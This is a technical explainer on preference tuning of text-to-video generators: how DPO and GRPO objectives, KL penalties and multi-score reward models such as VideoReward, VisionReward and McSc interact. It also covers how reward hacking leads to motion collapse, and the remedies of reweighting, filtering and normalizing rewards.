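# Balancing competing rewards and regularizing video preference optimization

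## How preference tuning of video generators works and why its rewards conflict

A text-to-video generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a short clip. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large collection of captioned images and videos, which teaches it what footage generally looks like. They then adjust it to make more of the videos people like, which is called preference tuning. This second stage is needed because a network that imitates web video well also reproduces its faults. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for adapting pretrained generators, lists motion blur and static scenes among those faults.

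Preference tuning trains a video generator to raise a score, which usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on human judgments that rates generated videos. One score is rarely enough, because viewers care about how sharp the frames are, how natural the motion is, how well the clip fits the prompt and whether a face stays the same. These measures conflict. A subject's appearance is easiest to keep consistent when the subject stays still, so a generator tuned strongly for reward can end up making sharp, stable clips with little motion. Researchers have tried to prevent this by combining rewards differently, by keeping the tuned model close to its starting point or to real footage, and by stopping training early.

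### From noise to video

*Wan* (2025) and *HunyuanVideo* (2024) describe two families of open video generators, both trained with flow matching. An encoder compresses each clip into a smaller block of numbers, called the latent. The network works on this latent rather than on pixels, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into frames.

Training works on mixtures of video and noise. Take the latent of a real clip, $x_0$, and a block of random noise of the same size, $x_1$. For a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, mix the two along a straight line:

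$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The velocity along this line, from clip to noise, is $v = x_1 - x_0$. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the prompt, and predicts the velocity. Training minimizes the squared error $\|v - v_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, where $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction. Suppose one number in the latent is 0.8 in the clip and −0.4 in the noise. Halfway along the line, the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. Going back half a unit of time from 0.2 at that velocity gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the value in the clip.

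To generate a new video, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$, computes the network's velocity, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats until $t=0$. Many different clips could have produced the same noisy mixture, so the network learns the average velocity over all of them, and its prediction becomes more precise as the noise decreases. Early steps settle the overall structure and late steps fill in detail, as Liu, He and Li (2026) explain in their survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*. The time labels here follow *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the public reward model VideoReward. The survey and *HunyuanVideo* reverse them, with noise at 0 and video at 1.

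### Reward minus drift

Most forms of preference tuning start from one objective. Write $y$ for the prompt, $r(x,y)$ for the reward of a video $x$, $p_\theta$ for the distribution of videos that the tuned model makes, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for that of the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning. Training looks for the $p_\theta$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x\mid y)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)\big)$$

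The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty: the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, times a coefficient $\beta$ that the developer chooses. This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x\mid y) = \frac{1}{Z(y)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(y)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The optimum is the reference model's distribution with each video weighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. When $\beta$ is large, the exponent stays near zero and the tuned model stays close to the reference model. When $\beta$ is small, slight differences in reward become large differences in probability, and the model concentrates on the videos with the highest rewards.

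Because the formula multiplies the reference distribution, the optimum inherits the reference model's tendencies. Pretrained generators often favor static scenes or very small movements because limited motion lowers the risk of visible errors, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. A KL penalty can therefore slow the loss of motion during tuning, but it cannot add motion that the reference model lacked.

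The best-known test of the KL penalty used still images. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to place the right objects in the right positions. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% both with and without the penalty. Image quality, measured separately, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. When they tuned for a human-preference score instead, leaving out the penalty did not hurt quality, but different random seeds began to give nearly the same picture. Using the penalty made training longer, and the model still failed on some prompts.

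In practice, training stops before the optimum, so how far the generator changes depends not only on $\beta$ but also on the number of updates and the number of weights that training may change. The VideoReward paper reports that too much tuning badly damaged the generator even while particular scores improved. Its developers restricted training to LoRA, a small set of added weights trained in place of the whole model.

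### DPO and GRPO

Two algorithms put this objective into practice. Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from language models, where *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced reinforcement learning with a simple loss on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives this loss by solving the optimum above for the reward and substituting the result into a formula for the probability that a person prefers one output to another. This cancels $Z$, so the loss needs only those pairs.

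For flow-matching video models the loss compares velocity errors. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the tuned model's squared velocity error on a noised video minus the reference model's error on the same input. A negative $\Delta$ means that the tuned model now predicts this video better than the reference does. With $x^w$ for the preferred video, $x^l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

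$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\Big(-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\big[\Delta(x^w) - \Delta(x^l)\big]\Big)$$

The loss falls when the model improves more on the preferred video than on the rejected one. It depends only on the gap between the two improvements, so it also falls if the model gets worse on the rejected video without improving on the preferred one.

A strict derivation makes $\beta$ vary with the noise level as $\beta(1-t)^2$, which almost removes the penalty at high noise. Liu and colleagues compared this version with a constant $\beta$ by counting how often VideoReward scored the tuned model's video above the pretrained model's. On one prompt set, the fading penalty improved visual and motion quality over the pretrained model at the expense of fit to the prompt, with win rates of 88%, 91% and 28% respectively. With a constant $\beta$, the win rates were 91%, 81% and 68%.

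Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the reward model in the training loop. For each prompt the generator makes a group of $G$ videos, and the reward model scores them. The advantage of video $i$ is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then makes the denoising steps behind above-average videos more likely and the rest less likely, by maximizing

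$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of denoising steps, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a step under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the video. Clipping keeps one batch from moving the model too far. Every step of a video gets the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed.

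GRPO needs sampling steps that have probabilities, but ordinary flow-matching sampling is deterministic after the initial noise. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues solved this by adding fresh noise at each step, with a correction that leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. The added noise also makes the KL penalty easy to compute. At each step, the penalty is the squared difference between the tuned and reference models' velocities, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level.

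If all the videos in a group are equally still, their motion scores are equal, so subtracting the group's average reduces each score to zero and the update does nothing to restore movement.

### What the scores measure

VideoReward, trained on human comparisons of paired videos, gives three scores that many later systems reuse. Visual quality (VQ) covers what a viewer could judge from a paused frame, such as clarity, detail and composition. Motion quality (MQ) covers how things move. Text alignment (TA) covers how well the video matches the prompt, including any actions and camera movements the prompt describes.

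VideoReward's second score, MQ, is narrower than its name suggests. Five of the six criteria in its instructions concern how clean the movement is: stability between frames, natural physics, fluidity, clean edges and freedom from blur. A still clip is unlikely to fail any of these. Only the sixth criterion, amplitude, gives a low score to a largely static video. VideoReward also computes VQ and MQ before it processes the prompt. Liu and colleagues chose this order so that a clip's visual scores would not change with the wording of the prompt, but it means that only TA, and not MQ, can take into account whether the user asked for a sprint or a sleeping cat.

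Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained the preference model *HPSv3* on 1.17 million comparisons between still images, in which annotators picked the better image for its looks, its match to the prompt and its coherence. Video researchers apply it to single frames, so it cannot measure motion. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), for instance, builds its visual-quality reward on HPSv3 and adds a separate reward for the amount of movement to keep the generator from producing image-like sequences.

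Most researchers check the result of tuning with VBench, a benchmark by Huang, He and colleagues (2023) that rates generators on 16 dimensions. The table lists the seven that concern the video itself rather than its fit to the prompt. The last column shows how a clip that repeats one sharp, attractive frame would score, based on the dimensions' definitions.

| VBench dimension | What it computes | Score of the frozen clip |
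|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Similarity of each frame's image features to those of the first and the previous frame | Maximum |
| Background consistency | The same, with features that describe the whole scene | Maximum |
| Temporal flickering | Average pixel difference between neighboring frames, on scenes meant to be static | Maximum |
| Motion smoothness | How well an interpolation network can restore every second frame from its neighbors | At or near maximum |
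| Imaging quality | Freedom from blur, noise and overexposure, frame by frame | High |
| Aesthetic quality | Predicted beauty, frame by frame | High |
| Dynamic Degree | Percentage of a model's videos that count as non-static | Counts as static |

Huang and colleagues added Dynamic Degree to VBench because some models made static videos even when the prompt described movement, which gave them an unfair advantage on the other temporal dimensions. VBench uses the network RAFT to estimate optical flow, which is how far each pixel moves between frames. It then averages the largest 5% of the flows, so that small moving objects count, and labels the video dynamic if the average passes a threshold. Because each video is only labeled dynamic or not, Dynamic Degree measures how many videos contain movement but not how good the movement is. A video with a lurching camera passes as easily as one of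 a running horse.

The conflict was already visible in the original comparison of four generators, all now long outdated. The generators with higher Dynamic Degree scored lower on both subject consistency and motion smoothness. CogVideo scored 42% on Dynamic Degree and 92.2 on subject consistency, followed by LaVie (50% and 91.4), ModelScope (66% and 89.9) and VideoCrafter (90% and 86.2). Part of this pattern reflects real difficulty, since a subject that turns and runs is harder to keep intact than one that stands still. Four models are too few to separate that difficulty from the advantage that still videos have on these metrics.

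### An invented example

Suppose the prompt is "a dog runs along a beach" and the generator makes three clips. The first shows a beautiful dog that does not move. In the second, the dog runs, with some blur around its legs. In the third, the dog shifts its weight and takes a step. The numbers in this example are made up and use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Clip | VQ | MQ | TA | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 |
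|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | **0.72** |
| Moving | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | **0.67** | 0.64 |
| In between | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The totals are weighted sums of the scores, with fixed weights. This is the standard way to turn several rewards into the single number that the objective requires. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) writes the sum as $R = w_{vq}S_{vq} + w_{mq}S_{mq} + w_{ta}S_{ta}$, and VideoReward's developers gave each score a weight of one third in their main experiment. In the invented case, equal weights rank the running dog first. The motionless dog ranks first if VQ carries more than about 45% of the total weight and MQ and TA share the rest equally.

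The size of $\beta$ determines how much such a flip matters. Under the second set of weights, the still clip leads the moving one by 0.08. Suppose the reference model generates the two equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal model then generates the still clip in 52% of the cases where it generates either one. With $\beta = 0.1$ the share is 69%, and with $\beta = 0.01$ it is over 99.9%. GRPO's normalization can also magnify the gap. In a group of just these two clips, the still one gets an advantage of +1 and the moving one −1, whether the gap is 0.08 or 0.8.

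None of the three clips beats another on every score, and the same holds for whole generators. The Pareto front is the set of models that cannot improve on one reward without losing on another. Choosing fixed weights for the rewards selects a point on that front, but some points cannot be reached with any weights. For example, the in-between clip scores slightly below the midpoint of the other two on all three rewards, so whatever the weights, either the still clip or the moving clip has a higher total.

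Real scores trade off similarly. Liu and colleagues steered their generator without tuning it, by adjusting its velocity during sampling to raise a weighted sum of rewards. With all the weight on TA, the steered videos beat the unsteered ones on TA in 70% of comparisons and on MQ in 46%. With the weight split between VQ and MQ, they won on VQ in 86% and on MQ in 93%, but on TA in only 27%. Win rates alone don't show whether the videos lost the action in the prompt or something else it asked for.

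### Two ways training goes wrong

Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure falls. In one form, motion collapse, generated videos lose most of their movement. The term "motion collapse" comes from video editing, where Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* that common rewards often rank slowed or frozen copies above originals that people clearly prefer.

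One possible cause is that the weights undervalue motion. Each score may be accurate, with the still dog rated higher for sharpness and lower for fit to the prompt. The still dog gets the higher total because sharpness has more weight than running. A perfect optimizer wouldn't fix this, since it would reach the same result faster.

The scores also stop being accurate on the videos the tuned model now makes. A reward model learns from a particular range of videos, and tuning pushes the generator out of that range. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the problem to the generator changing while the reward model stays fixed, so that the generator eventually overfits to quirks in the scoring. Su, Han and colleagues (2026) observed this in *CoRe* with a small Wan model. Within a few hundred updates, its outputs had left the range the reward model was trained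 on, and the reward kept rising while picture quality and motion fell. Their reward model scored noisy latents directly, which probably speeds up the process, because the generator can exploit small changes in the latent that no decoder filters out. A reward model that scores finished frames may stay accurate for longer.

A drop in motion can mean that the rewards are badly weighted or that one of the scores has become unreliable. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) reports that GRPO with VideoReward lowered the Dynamic Degree of the larger Wan2.1-14B model, often reducing movement in clips that were already nearly static, while the paper's own reward raised it from 58.6 to 70.8. The choice of reward mattered, but either cause could explain this result. To tell them apart, human raters have to judge the tuned model's videos separately for each score. If VQ, MQ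 and TA each still match the raters' judgments, changing the weights can fix the total. If MQ now gives higher scores to stiller videos, increasing its weight makes the loss of motion worse, and the developer has to either keep the generator within the range where MQ is reliable or retrain the reward model on the generator's current videos.

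## Preference pairs built from several scores in VideoReward, VisionReward and McSc

DPO needs one winner and one loser per pair, so a developer whose reward model gives several scores has to turn them into a single verdict. This is hard when the scores disagree, for example when one video shows a sharp but motionless dog and the other shows a blurrier dog running. Liu and colleagues average VideoReward's three scores and choose the video with the higher average as the winner. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discards pairs in which the scores disagree. *McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps such pairs but changes how much each video counts in the loss.

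### How VideoReward learned its three scores

To train VideoReward, Liu and colleagues gathered prompts from the internet, expanded them with a language model and removed those that were repetitive, unsafe or irrelevant to motion, leaving 16,000 prompts. They used twelve text-to-video generators, released between June 2023 and September 2024, to make 108,000 videos from these prompts. They then paired videos that different generators had made from the same prompt, which gave 182,000 examples.

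Three annotators judged each pair separately on VQ, MQ and TA, choosing one video or a tie each time. A fourth person settled disagreements. Separate judgments preserve conflicts between the scores that an overall verdict would have hidden. For example, the still dog can win on VQ while the running dog wins on TA.

The annotators also rated every video from 1 to 5 on the same three qualities. Reward models trained on the comparisons were more accurate than those trained on the ratings at every amount of data, although the gap narrowed as the data grew. People can often tell which of two videos is better even when they would give both the same rating.

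The usual way to learn scores from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one video. It has no place for ties. VideoReward uses an extension that does. For videos A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta\, e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(A = B) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,e^{r_A} e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A} + \theta\, e^{r_B})(\theta\, e^{r_A} + e^{r_B})}$$

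Swapping A and B gives the probability that B wins. The constant $\theta$ sets how readily people call a tie, and $\theta = 1$ gives the ordinary model. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the annotators' choices.

VideoReward uses $\theta = 5$. Two videos with equal scores tie 67% of the time, and each wins 17% of the time. A video needs a lead of about 1.6 points to have a 50% chance of winning. At that lead, the chance of a tie is 46%, and the lower-scoring video wins 4% of the time.

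Leaving ties out distorts the scores. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proved that if people who see no difference have to pick a winner at random, the ordinary model learns differences that are too small. With $\theta = 5$, a true difference of 1.6 would come out as 1.0. When VideoReward's developers trained the ordinary model without the tied pairs, it gave many ties a larger score difference than some pairs with a clear winner. Errors like these carry over into any sum of scores, so a difference in sharpness that no viewer notices could outweigh an obvious difference in motion.

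Modeling ties raised accuracy from 52% to 61% on visual quality and from 59% to 65% on motion quality when tied pairs were included, but hardly changed accuracy on pairs with a clear winner. On a benchmark of 26,457 pairs from newer generators, the final VideoReward model matched annotators' preferences on pairs with a clear winner 76% of the time for visual quality, 75% for motion quality and 72% for text alignment.

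Motion is also hard to judge in this benchmark. Random scores reach 59% accuracy on MQ when ties count, because calling every pair a tie is correct for every pair that annotators marked as tied. This implies that annotators saw no difference in motion quality in roughly 59% of pairs, compared with 47% for VQ and 37% for TA. If the training pairs were similar, they contained fewer clear preferences for MQ than for VQ or TA.

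Liu and colleagues normalize each score on a validation set so that one with a wide spread does not dominate, then average the scores.

Even with equal weights, one score can affect a pair's ranking more than the others. If two clips differ a lot in sharpness and only a little in motion, the difference in VQ determines which one wins.

### Flow-DPO on the averaged score

Flow-DPO is the velocity version of the DPO loss given earlier. Liu and colleagues used it to tune an in-house generator with 1 billion parameters. VideoReward labeled the training pairs in place of people, and the video with the higher average score was the winner. The researchers compared Flow-DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues training on the winners, and with Flow-RWR, which trains on all videos but weights each one's velocity error by the exponential of its reward.

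The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which VideoReward scored the tuned model's video above the pretrained model's. TA-Hard is a set of difficult prompts that combine two subjects with odd actions, such as a talking apple and a singing banana hosting a talent show. The TA-Hard percentages are consistent with a set of only about 71 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Method | VBench total | VQ / MQ / TA, VBench prompts | VQ / MQ / TA, TA-Hard |
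|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 83.19 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
| SFT | 82.31 | 51 / 65 / 53 | 58 / 76 / 58 |
| Flow-RWR | 82.27 | 52 / 64 / 53 | 62 / 79 / 56 |
| Flow-DPO, β fading with noise | 80.90 | 88 / 82 / 51 | 84 / 83 / 38 |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 83.41 | 93 / 69 / 75 | 77 / 71 / 73 |

The version with a fading β has the best MQ in the table but the worst VBench total. Liu and colleagues saw severe reward hacking in its videos and none with a constant β, so a developer who looked only at MQ would have picked the wrong model. The constant β scored 12 to 13 points lower on MQ wins but 24 to 35 points higher on TA. Human raters also preferred its videos to the pretrained model's. The comparison includes VBench totals but not Dynamic Degree, so it does not show whether either version reduced motion.

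According to the developers, a fading β does this because the penalty $\beta(1-t)^2$ is weakest at high noise, so the model concentrates on aligning those steps and trains unevenly. Another possible reason is that β also multiplies the size of each update in the DPO loss. At the start of training, when the tuned and reference models are identical, an update at $t = 0.9$ is only 1% of the size it would be with a constant β. Since low-noise steps mainly fill in detail, a model that learns mostly from them should produce better-looking videos but not follow the prompt any better, which is the pattern in the table.

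Liu and colleagues also trained on TA alone. With a constant β, the tuned model won on TA in 69% of comparisons on VBench prompts, 65% on the general prompt set VideoGen-Eval, and 85% on TA-Hard. They give no VQ or MQ win rates for this run. The nearest substitute is VBench's combined quality score, which barely changed with a constant β (from 84.37 to 84.28) and fell to 83.00 with a fading one. This is weak evidence that motion did not decline, because a combined score can stay level if consistency rises while motion falls.

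Surprisingly, training on the average of the VQ, MQ and TA scores improved TA more than training on TA alone, except on the hardest prompts. Its win rate was 75% on VBench prompts and 68% on VideoGen-Eval.

VideoReward's developers report that it is vulnerable to reward hacking, so optimizing heavily against it is still risky. To prevent damage from too much tuning, they suggested training on good videos alongside DPO. They used VideoReward only to label pairs before training. Later developers used it during training, where the generator can continuously exploit its mistakes.

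### Setting the weights while sampling

Flow-DPO fixes the balance between the scores before training. Flow-NRG, short for noisy reward guidance, lets a user choose it for each video and leaves the generator's weights alone. At every sampling step, a small reward model scores the unfinished latent, and the sampler shifts the velocity in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde v(x_t) = v(x_t) - s\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla r(x_t, y)$$

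Here $r$ is the weighted sum the user chose, $\nabla r$ is its gradient with respect to the latent, and $s$ sets the overall strength. Since the sampler steps against the velocity, subtracting the gradient moves the latent toward higher reward. The fraction is 9 at $t = 0.9$, 1 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.11 at $t = 0.1$, so most of the steering happens early, while the scene and its movement are still forming.

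VideoReward cannot steer generation directly because it scores finished frames. Decoding the latent at every step and passing gradients back through the decoder would also take a lot of memory. Liu and colleagues therefore built a reward model from the first 20 blocks of the video generator, which had already learned to process noisy latents, and trained it on noised pairs. They assumed that adding the same noise to both videos does not change which one is better. When they steered by MQ alone on TA-Hard, a reward model trained only on clean latents lowered the MQ win rate to 39%, while the one trained on noisy latents raised it to 75%.

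In the same test, when all the weight was on MQ, steered videos also won on VQ in 66% of comparisons but on TA in only 32%. Weights of 0.1 for VQ, 0.1 for MQ and 0.8 for TA improved all three scores, with win rates of 66.5%, 64% and 61% on VideoGen-Eval. Cutting the TA weight to 0.6 lowered the TA win rate to 53% and raised the other two by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

Steering by TA alone had given 70% on TA and 46% on MQ, which suggests that small weights on VQ and MQ are enough to restore motion quality. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the TA-only percentages are exactly 43, 33 and 50 out of 71 and so may come from TA-Hard rather than VideoGen-Eval, where the results table lists them.

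### VisionReward discards pairs whose scores disagree

VisionReward replaces three broad scores with 64 yes/no questions about a video, such as whether the movement is smooth or the camera stable. The questions fall into nine dimensions, among them stability, physics, preservation (whether objects keep their shape) and Dynamic, which covers how much things move. Xu and colleagues collected about 2 million human answers on 33,000 videos and trained a vision-language model to give the same answers. The reward is a weighted count of the yeses:

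$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{64} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[A_i = \text{yes}]$$

A logistic regression on 1,795 video pairs finds the weights $w_i$ that best predict which of two videos people prefer overall. Each dimension's score sums only the questions in that dimension.

Fitted weights reflect what raters care about, and these raters apparently cared little about movement. On the test prompts, videos from the untuned generator CogVideoX-5B averaged 4.303 in total reward, of which Dynamic contributed 0.053. Ordinary DPO on the total reduced Dynamic's contribution by 36%, to 0.034. This lowered the total by only 0.019, while better preservation raised it by 0.088, so this reward favors giving up a third of the motion for steadier shapes.

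Xu and colleagues left the weights unchanged and instead changed which pairs the generator trains on. A pair qualifies only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every dimension. This allows ties on some dimensions, though the paper's introduction describes the rule more strictly, as a consistent preference across all dimensions. Under this rule, the video of the still dog cannot be chosen over the video of the running one, however much sharper it is.

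The rule eliminates many possible pairs. For the smaller CogVideoX-2B, the team generated four videos for each of about 22,000 prompts, which gives six possible pairs per prompt and about 132,000 in all. The team kept about 9,400. The rule doesn't account for all of that loss, because pairs also had to pass a threshold on the total score.

The experiment on CogVideoX-5B isolates the effect of the rule better. Of the pairs that ordinary DPO would have used, 3,814 satisfied the rule and 1,456 did not, so it would have removed 28%. That is surprisingly few, because if nine scores varied independently and never tied, one video would be at least as good on all of them in under 1% of pairs. The dimensions must therefore mostly agree or tie in pairs with a clear overall winner. To get about 5,000 pairs both with and without the rule, the team lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 for the filtered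 set, which let in less decisive pairs.

| CogVideoX-5B | Alignment | Quality | Dynamic | Preservation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.733 | 0.660 | 0.053 | 0.653 | 4.303 |
| DPO on the total score | 1.697 | 0.680 | 0.034 | 0.741 | 4.515 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | 1.766 | 0.688 | 0.042 | 0.721 | 4.573 |

The filtered pairs gave a higher total than the unfiltered ones and reversed the drop in alignment. They also reduced the loss of motion, from a 36% drop in Dynamic to 21%. Dynamic still fell even though no winner in the training data had a lower Dynamic score than its loser. The earlier preprint, *VisionReward* (2024), also reports a drop for CogVideoX-2B, where training on filtered pairs lowered Dynamic from 0.047 to 0.036 while stability rose from 0.272 to 0.309 and preservation from 0.584 to 0.661.

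Ties probably explain this. Suppose both videos in a pair have equal motion and the winner preserves shapes better. The pair passes the filter and trains the generator to preserve shapes, but it doesn't penalize the generator for doing so by reducing motion. Requiring the winner to also have more motion would add that penalty but discard more pairs.

VisionReward selected the training pairs and also produced all the scores in the table. Human raters preferred videos from a model tuned with VisionReward to those from a model tuned with VideoScore, an older reward model. However, they were judging overall quality, and the fitted weights suggest that motion has little influence on overall judgments.

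### McSc changes the weights inside the loss

Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on 121,100 videos from public preference datasets to reason about each quality of a video in turn before comparing two videos overall. Videos that the model scored lower on motion had a strong tendency to score higher on static visual quality. This may partly reflect real differences in quality, since fast movement causes blur and broken shapes. Even so, picking winners by overall score will tend to favor videos with little motion.

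For each prompt, McSc takes the generated video with the highest overall score as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser. The reward model also scores how much the objects move ($m^{obj}$) and how much the camera moves ($m^{cam}$). The differences within the pair set two weights:

$$w_w = 0.5 + \sigma\big[(m^{obj}_w - m^{obj}_l) + (m^{cam}_w - m^{cam}_l)\big], \qquad w_l = 2 - w_w$$

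These weights multiply the two halves of the DPO loss, where $\Delta$ is again the tuned model's velocity error minus the reference model's:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,w_w\,\Delta(x^w) - w_l\,\Delta(x^l)\,]\big)$$

If both videos move equally, the logistic function gives 0.5, both weights are 1, and the loss is ordinary DPO. Otherwise each weight lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

The two dogs can serve as an example, with invented motion scores from 0 to 1. The still dog wins on overall score, but it scores only 0.1 for object motion and 0.2 for camera motion, while the running dog scores 0.7 and 0.4. The differences, −0.6 and −0.2, sum to −0.8, and $\sigma(-0.8) = 0.31$. The winner's weight is therefore 0.81 and the loser's is 1.19.

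Yang and colleagues say the lower weight on a still winner is meant to reduce the bias toward stillness. It does make the generator imitate the still dog less. But because the two weights always add up to 2, the loss also pushes the generator away from the running dog 19% harder. If the running dog had won, the weights would swap, and the running dog would again get 1.19, but as the example to imitate. The formula therefore gives moving videos more weight whether the generator is trained to imitate them or avoid them, and it is not obvious that this should increase motion.

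Motion recovered in the experiment, which used VideoCrafter2, an older diffusion model, as the generator. The comparison includes SFT and VideoDPO, an earlier method that selects its pairs with a different score and has no motion correction.

| VideoCrafter2 | VBench total | Dynamic Degree | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 80.44 | 42.50 | 96.85 | 97.73 |
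| SFT | 78.47 | 40.06 | 95.90 | 96.15 |
| VideoDPO | 81.93 | 32.64 | 95.69 | 92.18 |
| McSc, object motion only | 83.15 | 40.57 | 96.04 | 96.07 |
| McSc, camera motion only | 82.81 | 38.65 | 96.79 | 95.33 |
| McSc, both | 83.97 | 43.26 | 97.24 | 97.88 |

VideoDPO reduced VideoCrafter2's Dynamic Degree by almost a quarter. With both motion terms, McSc scored 0.8 points above the untuned model, which is better interpreted as no loss than as a gain. Smoothness and consistency also rose slightly, so McSc maintained motion without reducing stability. The VBench total can rise even when all three of these scores fall, as happened with VideoDPO.

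It is unclear how much of the recovery comes from the weights, because McSc also relabeled VideoDPO's dataset with its own reward model, so the two methods differ in both labels and loss. The Dynamic Degree comparison has no row for ordinary DPO on McSc's pairs, which would separate the two changes. Better labels alone might account for most of the jump from 32.64 to around 40. The three McSc rows are more informative because they differ only in the motion terms in the weights. Using both terms gave 2.7 points more than object motion alone and 4.6 more than camera motion alone, which suggests that the weights have some effect. However, the evidence for the formula is weak, since each setting was run only once, on one old generator, and the formula's logic is unclear.

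Yang and colleagues also tuned Wan2.1-1.3B, a newer flow-matching model, and raised its VBench total from 83.96 to 85.71. Flow-DPO with VideoReward reached 85.07. The gap between the two methods is small, and given VideoDPO's result, a higher total doesn't show whether motion improved.

### What happens to the still dog

Suppose again that the overall score puts too much weight on sharpness, so the video of the still dog scores higher than the video of the running one. Each remedy treats this pair differently.

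| Remedy | Effect on this pair | Motion before tuning | After DPO without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the sum | The running dog wins once sharpness has less weight | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Filter the pairs | The pair drops out | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Reweight the loss | The still dog wins, with weights of 0.81 and 1.19 | 42.50 | 32.64 | 43.26 |

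The sizes of the two effects are not comparable, because the filter's row gives VisionReward's Dynamic score on CogVideoX-5B and the reweighting row gives VBench's Dynamic Degree on VideoCrafter2. In the reweighting row, the DPO column gives results for VideoDPO, which uses different labels.

Only a change to the sum can teach the generator that the running dog is better. This remedy also keeps every pair in use, but someone has to choose the weights. Asking raters for overall preferences doesn't solve this, because VisionReward's regression on such preferences gave motion almost no weight. Flow-NRG does let a user try several weightings without retraining.

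The filter is useful when a developer does not trust the weights, because no choice of positive weights can reverse a pair in which one video is at least as good on every dimension and better on some. But it removes the pairs in which more motion was worth a little blur, so the generator gets no guidance on the trade-off that causes the problem. Reweighting keeps those pairs but does not change which video is preferred. If most of the preferred videos are static, training continues to favor static videos.

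The filter and the reweighting also need a score for how much motion a video contains. VideoReward does not provide one, so a developer who put its MQ score into McSc's formula would mostly give more weight to smooth videos.

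## LongCat-Video's sum of separately normalized rewards

DPO needs preference judgments before training starts, but with GRPO, a developer using several reward models must keep combining their scores as the generator changes. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to do this that later systems built on. LongCat-Video is an open video generator with 13.6 billion parameters from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Its developers tuned it with four rewards, normalizing each one separately and adding the results with equal weights. They expected the motion reward to counter the image-quality rewards' tendency to favor still videos.

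### What each reward looks at

Two of the four rewards come from HPSv3, which rates an image against a text. For the first, Meituan gives HPSv3 the generic text "A high-quality image" instead of the real prompt, so the score reflects only how good the frames look. Meituan then averages the scores over all frames, so every blurred frame lowers the clip's score.

For the second, HPSv3 also receives the video's caption, so the score reflects how well the frames fit it. This reward uses only the best-scoring 30% of frames, about 28 of the 93 in a training clip, to avoid penalizing videos whose content changes. Suppose the prompt asks for a dog that runs along a beach and jumps into the sea. In one clip, the frames that show the jump make up 30% of the total and score 10, while the rest score 6. Another clip is a still picture of a dog at the water's edge and scores 8 throughout. Averaging all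 the frames would favor the still clip by 8 to 7.2, but using the top 30% favors the moving one by 10 to 8. However, the other 65 frames can drift away from the caption without affecting this reward.

The motion reward is a version of VideoReward that Meituan fine-tuned on its own annotated videos. It is trained and run only on grayscale video because the color version gave higher scores to certain colors. A generator could have exploited this by changing its colors without improving the motion. Grayscale also reduced overfitting, with error on held-out videos starting to rise later in training than it did with color. However, it doesn't stop a still clip from easily earning points for steadiness.

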